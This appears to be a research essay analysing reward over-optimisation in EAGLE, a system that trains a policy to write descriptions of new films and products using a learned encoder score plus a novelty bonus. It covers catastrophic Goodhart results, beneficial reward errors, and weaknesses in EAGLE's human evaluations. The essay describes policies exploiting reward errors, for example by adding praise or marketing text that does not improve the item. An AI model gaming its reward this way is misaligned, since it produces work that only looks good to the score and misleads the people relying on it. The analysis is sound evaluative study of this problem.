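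They also compared their policy-gradient method with a direct method, which differentiates through the encoders to calculate how to change the student to raise the score. Policy gradients gave a lower FID for both rewards on both sets of images. With CLIP alone on the larger images, FID was 27.42 with policy gradients and 31.82 with the direct method. This may be because the direct method follows the encoder's gradient even where that raises the score without improving the image, while policy gradients use only the scores of sampled images. But the direct method also used a shortened gradient calculation and no random noise during sampling, and either could explain part of the gap. EAGLE also uses only sampled scores, so it may be slower to find the encoder's errors than a method that differentiates through the encoder.

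In a separate test, Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for images that compress to small files. The student's images shifted towards large areas of dark, nearly uniform colour, which is an easy way to make a small file.

### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge an encoder by its average error on data similar to its training data. In the artificial case above, the mean squared error of the score is 0.01 × 6² = 0.36. If only one output in a million were flawed, the error would be 0.000036 and few tests would detect a problem, but a policy that learned to produce only flawed outputs would still have a true value of −1.

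A policy's regret is how far its true value falls short of the best possible policy's. Low average error guarantees low regret if no output is too rare in the training distribution. Suppose there are finitely many possible outputs, each has a probability of at least q in that distribution, and the mean squared error is ε. An output whose score is wrong by δ adds at least qδ² to the mean squared error, so no score can be wrong by more than √(ε/q). The top-scoring output scores at least as high as the truly best one, and each of these two scores is wrong by at most √(ε/q), so a policy that always chooses the top-scoring output has a regret of at most 2√(ε/q).

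For a fixed q, a small enough average error makes the regret as small as desired. But with ε = 0.0001 and q = one in a million, the upper bound on the regret is 2 × √100 = 20, which is useless for films rated from one to five, where the regret can't exceed 4 anyway. There are so many possible page-long descriptions that most would have probabilities far below one in a million, and some would have zero probability.

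More data does not necessarily solve this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result about linear rewards fitted to comparisons. The fitted reward converges on the true one, yet a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant outputs well enough.

### Heavy tails

The size of the rarest errors matters too. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as 1/x³ does. A normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

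A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the reference policy by producing enormous scores very rarely. Suppose the probability of scoring above x is 1/x³ under the reference policy. A new policy produces outputs that score above 1,000 once in every 100 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15. Their probability has risen from one in a billion to one in a hundred, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 because they are still a small share of all outputs. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the average score rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.0003. If the reference policy's scores followed a standard normal distribution, producing outputs above 1,000 once in every 100 attempts would take a divergence of about 5,000.

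If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a noticeably higher true value. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this result, in which the score is arbitrarily high but the true value is no better than at the start. This part of their work doesn't require error and true value to be independent, but it assumes that the policy's choices fully determine the output and that the reward depends only on the finished output. The first of these assumptions holds for a chatbot writing its own answer, but in EAGLE it holds only if the rewriting model always gives the same rewrite for the same request.

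The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value could grow too.

With light tails, weakening the KL penalty can instead raise the average true value without limit. This happens if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. The tails also matter when only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold are kept. If the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. If the independent errors instead have very light tails, as in the normal case at the start of this section, and the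 true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. The scores of a chatbot's answers looked roughly normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but the highest-scoring ones they found were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

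These findings do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because error and true value are not independent. If a policy finds outputs with large errors, those outputs may also have features that people dislike. The artificial case with 1% flawed outputs is an extreme example, since every large error belongs to a bad output.

Removing the average bias at each level of true value would not be enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the error averages zero at every level of true value. The error has a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. At very high thresholds, almost every output that passes does so because of a large error, so its true value is at most 1. The paper gives the limiting average true value as 0, but a direct calculation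 gives 1, because among those outputs the ones with higher true value need a smaller error to pass. In both cases the average levels off, whereas independent errors would have let it grow without limit.

### Errors that do little harm or even help

Some errors have almost no effect on training, and a few speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial by how they affect the rise in true reward under policy-gradient training. The theory covers a single prompt with a finite list of outputs. It assumes exact gradients, very small training steps and a linear softmax policy, in which the probability of an output depends on a weighted sum of its features.

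If the outputs have no features in common and their feature vectors all have length 1, the weighted sum for an output y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its score and r̄ the policy's current average score. An output that scores below average loses ground. If a terrible film should score −3 but scores −1, and the average is 0, the error is normally benign because the policy moves away from the film in either case.

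An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that the policy already produces often. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When trained on the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and then stalled, because the best output had become too rare to have much influence. When the mediocre output scored −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. By analogy, an encoder error that gave competent but familiar thrillers low scores might help EAGLE's policy find something better.

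The same effect makes some moderate overestimates harmful. A bad film with a middling score may never be the highest-scoring option, but if the policy produces it often, it can stall training for a long time.

The rate above also depends on the output's current probability, so errors on rare outputs have little influence at first. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, one flawed output among 1,000 is enough to win. Shang and colleagues prove that if the score is wrong only on sufficiently rare outputs, the trained policy stays close to the policy that training on the true reward would produce. But this guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1, the largest error is 2, and the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of outputs must differ by no more than 0.1. After one unit of training time, as the paper defines it, the guarantee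 applies only if the flawed outputs started with a total probability below about five in a million. Each further unit lowers this limit by a factor of about 22,000.

The theory has some practical support. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both.

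In another experiment, four language models were trained with 13 reward models each to test whether accuracy in ranking answers predicted which reward models would work best. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when it ignored ranking mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help. Even with these adjustments, the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

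## Why the search for content gaps is especially exposed

Any policy trained on a learned score can drift towards outputs that the score gets wrong. In the search for content gaps, the reward also pays for moving in that direction. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Developers fit the encoder to films that exist.
- The encoder's error tends to grow with distance from those films.
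- The novelty term pays for distance from those films.
- So, other things being equal, the policy earns more for films on which the encoder is less reliable.

### How far the premises hold

Developers have to fit the encoder to existing films, because only those have ratings. Language models write the descriptions of existing and invented films in the same format, so the style of the new descriptions should match the training data, but only the descriptions of existing films contain details that identify a known film. The description of the first *Star Wars* film, for example, names Luke Skywalker, Darth Vader and the Death Star. Tennenholtz and colleagues built their encoder from a language model that was probably trained on a great deal of text about that film, so the encoder may partly identify the film from its description and use information about its reception. It could do the same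 for the real films in a test set, but not for a film that nobody has made.

The claim that a learned model's error grows with distance from its training data is common in machine-learning-based design. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes this as a dilemma for protein designers, because an algorithm that looks for new property values has to search away from the training data, where the model is least trustworthy.

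Engineers already use distance in embedding space as a warning sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) flags an image as unfamiliar when the distance from its embedding to the k-th nearest training image exceeds a threshold. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. With k = 3, EAGLE's novelty term is three times that average, so EAGLE rewards a quantity that engineers elsewhere treat as a reason for distrust. The comparison is imperfect, because the image methods use a network's internal features while EAGLE uses the encoder's output. An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lead to a large error.

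One objection is that the novelty term measures distance between embeddings, while the encoder's accuracy depends on the text. A romantic comedy set in a retirement home might combine familiar elements but appeal to an audience that no existing film has. Its embedding would be far from those of existing films but might still be accurate. An incoherent description might get an embedding close to an existing film's and earn almost no novelty reward.

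Still, distance between embeddings is linked to distance between texts. Suppose that changing a description by one unit, on some measure of text difference, never moves its embedding by more than L. If a new description's embedding is at least D away from those of all the training descriptions, its text must differ from each of theirs by at least D/L. With D = 6 and L = 2, the difference is at least 3. High novelty therefore implies an unfamiliar text unless L is large, meaning that a small change of wording can move the embedding a long way. Sometimes it should, since changing "documentary" to "musical" changes the audience. But a large L also gives the policy more chances to find wordings that move the embedding without a corresponding change in the audience.

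A content gap can also lie between existing films, where the encoder only has to interpolate, but the novelty term is larger far outside them. Suppose six films lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. At 4, the middle of the gap, the distances to the three nearest films are 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7, the largest total anywhere in the gap. At 10, beyond all the films, the distances are 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 9, and the total grows by 3 with every further unit.

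The predicted rating barely constrains the search, because it depends only on how far the film's vector extends in the direction of the user's. In the first section's example, with the user at (1, 0.5), the candidate film at (3, 2) had a predicted rating of 4, and its distances to the three nearest films summed to 6. A film at (8, −8) also has a predicted rating of 4, but its distances to the three nearest films sum to about 31. In a space with 64 dimensions, a film can move in 63 independent directions without changing a given user's predicted rating.

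The argument therefore establishes a tendency whose strength depends on λ, the weight on novelty. A λ close to zero weakens the push away from existing films, but it also weakens the protection against near-copies.

### Random error looks like novelty

Encoder error affects the two parts of the utility differently. Suppose a film would earn the embedding z, but the encoder returns z + e, where the n entries of e are independent, average zero and have variance s². The predicted rating changes by u · e, which averages zero. The squared distance to an existing film at f becomes

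‖z + e − f‖² = ‖z − f‖² + 2e · (z − f) + ‖e‖².

The middle term averages zero, but the last is a sum of n squares that each average s². If d is the true distance, the expected squared distance is therefore

d² + ns².

With n = 64 and s = 0.1, the error adds 64 × 0.01 = 0.64 to the expected squared distance. For a film whose true distance is 0.6, the total is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the measured distance is about 1.0 (root mean square).

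| True distance | Measured distance, s = 0.1 | Measured distance, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

This inflation occurs even without selection, because a random error in 64 dimensions nearly always makes a nearby film look further away. An error in the predicted rating, by contrast, is as likely to lower the score as to raise it until someone picks the top scorers. If the errors are normally distributed and s = 0.1, a true distance of 0.6 will usually measure between about 0.8 and 1.15, and almost never less than 0.6. The effect is greatest for near-copies, which the novelty term is supposed to exclude.

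If s were the same for every description, the inflation would mostly weaken the incentive to move away from existing films. Going from an exact copy to a true distance of 0.6 would add only 0.2 to the measured distance. The problem is more serious when some descriptions are harder to encode than others. Suppose a film has three neighbours at a true distance of 0.6. If a rewrite doubles s from 0.1 to 0.2 without changing the film itself, the three measured distances grow by about 2.1 in total. With λ = 1, this adds about 2.1 points of utility, about as much as two extra stars.

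For user profiles, Tennenholtz and colleagues tested whether the encoder's average error was smaller than the average distance between nearest neighbours. An encoder can pass this test and still have errors large enough to matter. Suppose a film encoder's errors were 80% of that distance and unrelated to the film's true position. A neighbour at that distance would then seem √(1 + 0.8²), or about 1.28, times its true distance away.

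The calculation assumes that the positions of existing films are exact. In the general form of EAGLE's utility, the encoder supplies those positions too. If their errors are independent and just as large, the added term doubles to 2ns². Errors that similar descriptions share would cancel out.

### Errors that hide novelty

Squared-error training can also have the opposite effect, because at best it teaches the encoder to return the average embedding of the films people could make from a description. For a vague description, that average is close to the average of all films, so the encoder will tend to place the description nearer to existing films than the finished film would be.

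Suppose the encoder returns this average exactly, and let r be the difference between the finished film's embedding and the average. For any given description, r averages zero, so the earlier algebra applies with the true and measured distances swapped. The expected squared true distance is the measured squared distance plus the variance of r, summed over its entries. If that sum is 0.64, a film measured at a distance of 0.6 will actually be about 1.0 away.

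A real encoder will have both kinds of error. Limited training data tends to make it overestimate distances, while information missing from the description tends to make it underestimate them. Training encourages the encoder to average only on descriptions like those in the data, so its estimates may not stay conservative on more unusual texts.

An encoder that places all nonsense near the average film gives some protection, because a policy can't get much novelty reward from nonsense. But it will also make the descriptions of some real content gaps look ordinary, so the search will miss them.

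Averaging can also create a false gap. Suppose a description of a religious drama is equally likely to become a devout film at (3, 2) or a satire at (3, −2), and many films of both kinds already exist. Even an encoder that predicts the average perfectly returns (3, 0), which is two units from either group. If no films lie in between, the description receives a novelty reward, although any film made from it would join one of the existing groups.

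### What ratings leave open

Ratings stop at five stars, but the dot product used to predict them has no upper limit. If the film at (3, 2) moved to (6, 4), its predicted rating would double from 4 to 8. Fitting does not prevent this, because it compares predictions only with existing ratings. Capping the predicted rating at 5 would remove part of the incentive to lengthen the vector, but the novelty term would still reward a longer one.

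Films with few ratings also get shorter vectors, because the factorisation's penalty shrinks them. Two obscure films with quite different audiences can therefore both end up near the origin and look alike.

Distances are less certain than dot products for a more general reason. Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, points out that for any invertible matrix A, replacing every film vector z by Az and every user vector u by (A⁻¹)ᵀu leaves all the dot products unchanged. The distances between films can still change, so the ratings can't determine which distances are right.

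For example, we can multiply the second entry of every film vector by 10 and divide the second entry of every user vector by 10. The user at (1, 0.5) moves to (1, 0.05) and the candidate film at (3, 2) moves to (3, 20), so the predicted rating is still 3 + 1 = 4. But the candidate's distances to its three nearest films change from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 10 and 30, which makes the novelty term seven times as large, and a different film is now the nearest.

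The penalty on long vectors can remove much of this freedom, depending on its form. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two penalties in linear models. If the penalty applies to the product of the two fitted matrices, any stretching of the axes is still allowed. In one extreme case, an allowed stretch makes every pair of different items completely dissimilar by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors. All the items are then equally far apart, so distance carries no information. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as is usual in matrix factorisation, it allows only rotations, which do not affect distances. The standard form of EAGLE's procedure penalises user and film vectors separately, so its distances are probably well defined.

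They may still be a poor measure of how different two films are. Suppose every film vector is multiplied by c and every user vector is divided by c. The predictions stay the same, while the penalty becomes proportional to

c²F + G/c²

where F and G are the total squared lengths of the film vectors and the user vectors. This is smallest when c⁴ = G/F. If the number of users doubled, with the same mix of tastes and the same predictions, G would double and the best c would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. All distances between films would grow by 19% although neither the films nor the tastes had changed. The novelty term would then carry more weight unless someone reduced λ.

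Stark adds that two penalties can each give a unique solution but different distances. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the unique scaling gives the best measure of similarity. When they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the similarities between items varied greatly with the penalty and the scaling. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) warns that changing the random seed can also change the embeddings and recommendations, even with the same model and data. A content gap that appears with one seed and disappears with another is poor evidence of unmet demand.

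*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the similarity measure, and proves that forcing vectors to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch the axes. In EAGLE, this would also limit the distance between any two films to 2 and the predicted rating to the length of the user's vector. But the vectors for a good film and a bad film of the same type could no longer differ in length, so their direction would have to encode quality as well as type.

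### The same dilemma in protein design

Protein designers search for sequences with a desired property, such as bright fluorescence, and often use a learned model called an oracle to predict that property. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) shows in a one-dimensional example how an oracle can mislead the search. The true function had two bumps, and the oracle, a small neural network, was trained on data from only half the range. Outside that half, its predictions kept rising where the true value fell rapidly to zero.

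Their method starts from a model p(x) of the oracle's training inputs. It samples designs in proportion to

p(x) × P(S | x)

where P(S | x) is the oracle's estimate of the probability that design x has the desired property S. A design unlike the training data has a small p(x), so it needs a much better prediction to be worth sampling. Distance from the training data therefore counts against a design here, whereas in EAGLE's utility it counts in favour.

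Brookes and colleagues compared their method, conditioning by adaptive sampling, with seven others on a simulated fluorescence task. A separate model, fitted to real measurements, supplied the "true" brightness of any protein sequence. They trained the oracles on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so finding a bright protein required extrapolation. Three methods that used no information about the training inputs found sequences that the oracle scored highly but whose true brightness was low. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true values. Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that a prior can also mislead a search. In a search for content gaps, a prior that strongly favoured familiar films would defeat the purpose.

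Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) examined in *Overconfident Oracles* whether such oracles are good enough to compare design methods. They ran 12 methods on two tasks, one with DNA sequences 50 letters long and one with fluorescent proteins, and drew 128 sequences from each trained method. When they retrained the same type of oracle with five random seeds, three different methods came first on the protein task, depending on the seed. Changing the oracle's architecture also changed the rankings, and one method came first under one oracle but tenth under the other two.

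The DNA dataset contains 280,000 sequences, less than 0.001% of those possible, and its highest measured score is 0.73. The oracle scored an all-A sequence at 0.78 and an all-T sequence at 0.86. These scores are very implausible, though not proven errors, because nobody had measured either sequence.

Surana and colleagues studied the errors directly on a smaller problem, where laboratory measurements exist for all 65,536 possible DNA sequences of eight letters. They trained an oracle on 1% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The errors were larger on the unseen sequences and significant at both ends of the scale. This is a problem for a search, which depends on the oracle being right about the best candidates.

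They also checked whether the designs had ordinary biophysical properties. A sequence counted as valid if it fell within the middle 99% of a reference dataset on every measure. On the DNA task, fewer than 30% of the sequences from the method that ranked first under all five seeds were valid when measured against the task's own data. For REINFORCE, the training algorithm EAGLE uses, more than 90% were valid, but it ranked second from last on score. So policy-gradient training does not always take a search far from the data. However, the DNA task rewarded only the predicted property, while EAGLE also rewards distance.

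### Why a bonus for distance is riskier for films

Fannjiang and Listgarten argue that an explicit reward for diversity is often unnecessary in protein design. If the goal is a new property value, a search that properly accounts for the oracle's uncertainty will explore as widely as it needs to. They make an exception when the sequence itself has to be new, for instance to avoid a patent. A content gap is closer to that exception, since by definition it must differ from existing items. Some novelty requirement is therefore reasonable, but a minimum distance would be enough to exclude near-copies without rewarding ever greater distances.

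A common rule in protein design, the upper confidence bound, scores each candidate by

predicted value + weight × standard deviation of the prediction.

If distance is a rough measure of uncertainty, EAGLE's utility includes a bonus for uncertainty similar to the one used in protein design. The bonus makes sense in protein design because a laboratory then makes the protein and measures it. If the prediction was too high, the new measurement corrects the model before the next round. EAGLE's training loop has no measurement to correct a bad prediction. Autofocusing, which refits an oracle during the search, can't supply one because it only reweights existing data.

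Laboratory measurements are also imperfect. According to Fannjiang and Listgarten, experiments that measure the property directly typically cover a few dozen to a few thousand sequences. Faster methods can cover hundreds of thousands or even millions, but they measure a biased proxy for the property. Both kinds still give information about the new protein itself.

Getting ratings for an unmade film would mean making it, which could take years and cost millions. People can read a description and say whether they would watch the film, as raters did in EAGLE's evaluation, but they are judging the text. The problem is less severe for cheaper content. A video platform could commission a short video and collect viewers' reactions within days, then use them to correct the encoder, much as a laboratory corrects an oracle.

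For films, developers could at least measure how quickly encoder error grows with distance. They could leave a whole genre out of the encoder's training data while keeping its ratings in the factorisation, then compare the encoder's output for those films with their behavioural embeddings. This would test the second premise on films with known ratings. But the test would cover only films that somebody had chosen to make, and a policy rewarded for novelty may propose much stranger ones.

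## What the EAGLE experiments do and do not show

The films that EAGLE proposes do not exist, so Tennenholtz and colleagues paid 124 contractors to compare written descriptions. Raters saw the description of a real film and the description that EAGLE had made from it in five edits. The two appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

Each rater judged every version of the system twice. For one comparison, the rater read a MovieLens user's profile and chose which of two films that user would prefer. For the other, the rater scored 10 to 20 popular films and wrote a profile of their own tastes. EAGLE then tailored a film to that profile, and the rater said which of the two films they would rather watch. Raters also said how much they agreed that the two films were different.

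Tennenholtz and colleagues report the share of comparisons that the generated films won and the average learned utility, which comes from the same encoder that supplied the reward. The utilities lie between 0.49 and 0.80, so they can't be ratings on a one-to-five scale plus a positive novelty term. The paper doesn't explain the scale or give the value of λ, so it is unclear how much of a utility comes from predicted appeal and how much from novelty.

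### What the raters' choices measure

The raters' choices are the closest measure of true value in these experiments, but they are still a proxy. Many of the real films were famous, and their descriptions named characters such as Luke Skywalker, so raters could often tell which film was real. Some may have favoured a film they knew, and others one they had not seen. The questionnaire asked whether each film was real, but Tennenholtz and colleagues do not report the answers.

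Length may also have affected the ratings. The plot summary of the real *Toy Story 2* has fewer than 90 words, and the generated one has more than 400. Raters may have found the longer text more appealing because it gave them more to imagine.

Another problem is that the policy reads the user's profile before requesting each edit, and the rater then checks the result against the same profile. Raters can therefore favour a description that echoes the profile, even if the user would not enjoy the film. The learned utility uses the user's embedding rather than the profile, so agreement between the score and the raters is still some evidence for the encoder.

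When rating difference, human raters compared the new film only with the film it started from. EAGLE's novelty term rewards distance from the three nearest films in the whole dataset, which the raters did not assess.

### Before and after training

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the three reference policies and the policies trained from them. In the table below, "Best next edit" is the reference policy trained on the highest-scoring edits.

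| Reference policy | Learned utility | Wins, judged for the user | Wins, judged for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.49 → 0.65 | 59% → 69% | 62% → 64% |
| Best next edit | 0.58 → 0.69 | 62% → 71% | 60% → 69% |
| G-optimal design | 0.51 → 0.74 | 51% → 76% | 67% → 74% |

All nine figures rose with training, which is the best evidence in the paper that the encoder's score tracks something people want. The three trained policies also rank in the same order on the score and both human measures.

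However, the sampling error is large. If each rater made one comparison per version for each kind of profile, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The rise from 51% to 76% is far too big to be chance. The other five rises in the human figures are each within two standard errors, and so are the differences between the three trained policies. They all point the same way, though, which is some evidence that they are real.

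If the raters' choices are a fair guide to true value, training left the policies better than they started, so this was not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. But over-optimisation could still have happened unnoticed, because Tennenholtz and colleagues report results only from before and after training. In the earlier invented example of four saved versions, someone who tested only the first and third would see an improvement and miss the fall after the second.

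### Versions on which the score and the raters disagree

The other comparisons start from the best EAGLE policy, which is based on the G-optimal design, and change one thing at a time. This policy's utility is 0.74 in one of the paper's tables and 0.75 in the others. The comparisons also include ELM, which searches among vectors and decodes the result.

| Version | Learned utility | Wins, judged for the user | Wins, judged for the rater |
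|---|---|---|---|
| Best EAGLE policy | 0.75 | 76% | 74% |
| Gemini Ultra rewrites during training | 0.80 | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 rewrites during the test | 0.65 | 86% | 78% |
| No personalised edits | 0.56 | 54% | 59% |
| All five edits in one step | 0.71 | 67% | 70% |
| Single edits and bundles of edits | 0.74 | 88% | 92% |
| ELM | 0.57 | 31% | 37% |

Removing the personalised edits lowered both the score and the raters' preference, and so did making all five edits at once. The other changes are harder to explain if the score is accurate.

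When GPT-4 did the rewriting, the utility fell by 0.10 while the share of wins for the user rose by 10 points. Tennenholtz and colleagues take this as a sign that EAGLE is robust to a change of rewriting model. The result also suggests that the encoder and the raters respond to different things. The encoder was trained on descriptions by Gemini Ultra, so it may have placed good films badly because of GPT-4's style. Or GPT-4 may simply write more attractive prose, which should not raise the utility.

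One policy could choose bundles of five edits as well as single edits, so over several steps it could change a film much more than the standard policy could. The two policies had practically the same utility, but raters choosing for themselves preferred the bundle policy's films 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the standard policy's. The learned utility did not capture whatever the raters liked about the bundle policy's films.

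The policy trained with Gemini Ultra as the rewriting model has the highest utility, but raters liked its films slightly less than the standard policy's. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, because the policy was trained with the same model used in the test and so could raise utility more effectively. However, the drops of 2 and 8 points in the raters' judgements are small enough to be chance.

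Across all 12 versions in the two tables, the correlation between learned utility and the share of wins for the user is about 0.68. Among the seven versions with the highest utilities, all EAGLE policies, it is about 0.04. That second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven points, and a narrow range of utilities would also weaken the correlation. But over-optimisation would appear first among the versions with the highest utilities, and there learned utility did not help predict which films people would prefer.

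### How to read the ELM result

ELM's utility (0.57) is almost the same as that of the reference policy trained on the best next edits (0.58), yet raters preferred ELM's films half as often (31% against 62%). How to interpret this depends on where Tennenholtz and colleagues measured the utility, which the paper doesn't make clear.

If 0.57 is the utility of the vector that the search found, it was calculated without evaluating the text. The decoder may have written a description that belongs elsewhere in the space, and that error would explain the low share of wins. Tennenholtz and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, pointing to ELM's limited ability to generalise and the risk that a search among vectors leaves the region where real films lie.

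If Tennenholtz and colleagues instead put ELM's descriptions through the encoder, 0.57 is a serious error, because the encoder gave nearly equal scores to two sets of texts that people valued very differently. They could have done this, since they had re-embedded ELM's output in their earlier work. Even then, part of the gap might come from writing quality, since ELM's decoder wrote its descriptions and Gemini Ultra wrote the reference policy's.

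### Films that users already rated highly

EAGLE did worse when it started from a film the user already liked. It raised average utility by about 30% for films with one to three stars, from around 0.54 to 0.70, but lowered it by about 5% for films with four or five stars, from around 0.87 to 0.83. The starting utilities are inferred from the final averages and the percentage changes.

Tennenholtz and colleagues expected this because ratings are capped at five stars. The dot product has no such cap, but the encoder was trained on films whose embeddings had been fitted to ratings of at most five, so it may rarely return a vector that scores above five.

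Regression to the mean could also explain the fall. When a user gives a film five stars, that rating helps determine both the user's vector and the film's, which raises the predicted rating. The user has not rated the rewritten film, so its predicted rating gets no such boost.

Neither explanation involves over-optimisation, which requires the learned utility to rise. As a remedy, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest offering a new film only if its utility is higher than the original's. This would remove many poor rewrites, but it relies on the same encoder, so it would also keep any poor rewrite that the encoder overrates.

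### The Amazon experiment

The second experiment used Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewellery dataset, which has 5.7 million reviews of 1.5 million products. It used a tree search instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The search sampled branching sequences of five edits and kept the end result with the highest utility. This is close to best-of-n sampling, so it optimises the score directly.

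The trained policy had a utility of 0.69, against 0.45 for the reference policy, and a win rate of 64%, against 33%. A Gemini model answered the raters' questions in place of humans. If a Gemini model also did the rewriting, as in most of the film experiments, the judge may have favoured a familiar style. The result shows that ratings from a second model, which never saw the embeddings, changed in the same direction as the utility score. It does not show whether shoppers would agree.

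Tennenholtz and colleagues observed that the results depended heavily on the quality of the user profiles, as one of their samples illustrates. The product was a men's undershirt with room for a concealed gun, and the profile described the user as a parent who bought clothes for a daughter. The edits removed the reference to weapons and added a promise of sizes and colours "to perfectly match your child's wardrobe", but the product was still a men's undershirt.

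Another sample resembles the earlier test case in which a policy adds praise without improving the film. The edit instruction was to highlight positive customer reviews in the description of a shearling-lined shoe. The new text invites readers to find out why customers "rave" about the shoe, followed by an empty placeholder where a link to the reviews should be. With a perfect encoder, this change would not raise the score, but Tennenholtz and colleagues do not report scores for individual samples, so readers cannot check whether it did with theirs.

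### Sample films

The paper prints 11 generated films in full. The one based on *Toy Story 2* was for a user who liked heartwarming, family-friendly films with an uplifting tone. The policy's last three requests were to give Al, the toy collector who steals Woody, a backstory, to show his childhood in flashbacks, and to explain why his parents neglected him. In the finished plot, the toys watch "in horror" as the parents scold young Al and ignore his pleas for affection. His father grew up in an abusive household, and his mother has depression. Among the reasons to dislike the film, the rewriting model listed that these themes could overwhelm the series' lighthearted tone.

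This is weak evidence of reward hacking, although it looks like a poor match. The same profile mentions redemption, forgiveness and the importance of family, and the film ends with Al reformed and reconciled with his parents, so the user might have liked it. Even if they didn't, a single disliked film would be little evidence.

The film based on the first *Harry Potter* raises a different doubt, about the assumption that the rewriting model always produces a film someone could make. Its user liked dramas with social commentary, and the policy's first request was for exactly that. The next three requests were about camerawork and editing, and the fifth was for a traditional musical score. The final plot has no named characters and no social commentary. An unnamed figure runs through a city, enters a warehouse and confronts a "nemesis", while most of the text describes the music. A director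 could make such a wide range of films from this description that even a perfect encoder could only return an average over them.

Other samples depart from the format the encoder learned, which has five reasons to like a film and five to dislike it. Three of the 11 generated films have ten reasons to like them and only seven or eight to dislike them. One of the three, a science fiction film that began as *The Amazing Spider-Man*, is described in its plot summary as "a cinematic tour de force" and also has a slogan and a marketing plan. Five of the 55 edits used to generate the 11 films are for marketing campaigns or special screenings, which would not change the film itself. The pool of candidate edits already included a category for audience appeal, so the reference policy may have made such requests just as often. Comparing their frequency before and after training would show whether the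 reward had encouraged them.

### Missing measurements

The most important gap in this evidence is the lack of information about the encoder's accuracy. Tennenholtz and colleagues do not report its error on the real films in their test set, and they did not estimate its error on generated descriptions. The only encoder they scored the results with was the one used for the reward.

Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. Tennenholtz and colleagues released no code or data, explaining that others could regenerate the dataset from the printed prompts and the Gemini API. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) lists editing existing items and generating new ones among the field's new paradigms, but no one appears to have independently replicated EAGLE so far.

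### An experiment that could detect over-optimisation

A more informative experiment would need a held-out encoder, meaning one that developers train separately and use only to check results. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers choose a few hundred MovieLens users as test users and divide all the others into two groups at random. They factorise each group's ratings separately, with half of each test user's ratings in each factorisation. Every test user then has a vector in both embedding spaces.
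2. They train one encoder for each space, starting from different language models. The first supplies the reward and the second is the held-out encoder.
3. They train several EAGLE policies with different random seeds, a weak KL penalty and more than the original 30,000 steps. They save each policy before training and at regular intervals.
4. Every saved policy edits the same films for the same users. Both encoders score the results, with the predicted rating and the novelty term recorded separately.
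5. Human raters compare each new film with one from the reference policy instead of with a famous original. Before they see the descriptions, a fixed language model cuts them all to the same length and removes the lists of reasons.

The raters could also help measure the encoder's error. If a few hundred of them each scored dozens of existing films, they would have user vectors too, and the least-squares step of matrix factorisation could turn their ratings of a new description into an embedding. The distance between this embedding and the encoder's output would estimate the error. Because people may rate a description differently from the film itself, the researchers would have to repeat the procedure with descriptions of obscure real films and compare the resulting embeddings with those fitted to viewers' ratings. The method needs hundreds of ratings per description, so it would be practical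 only for a small sample from each saved policy.

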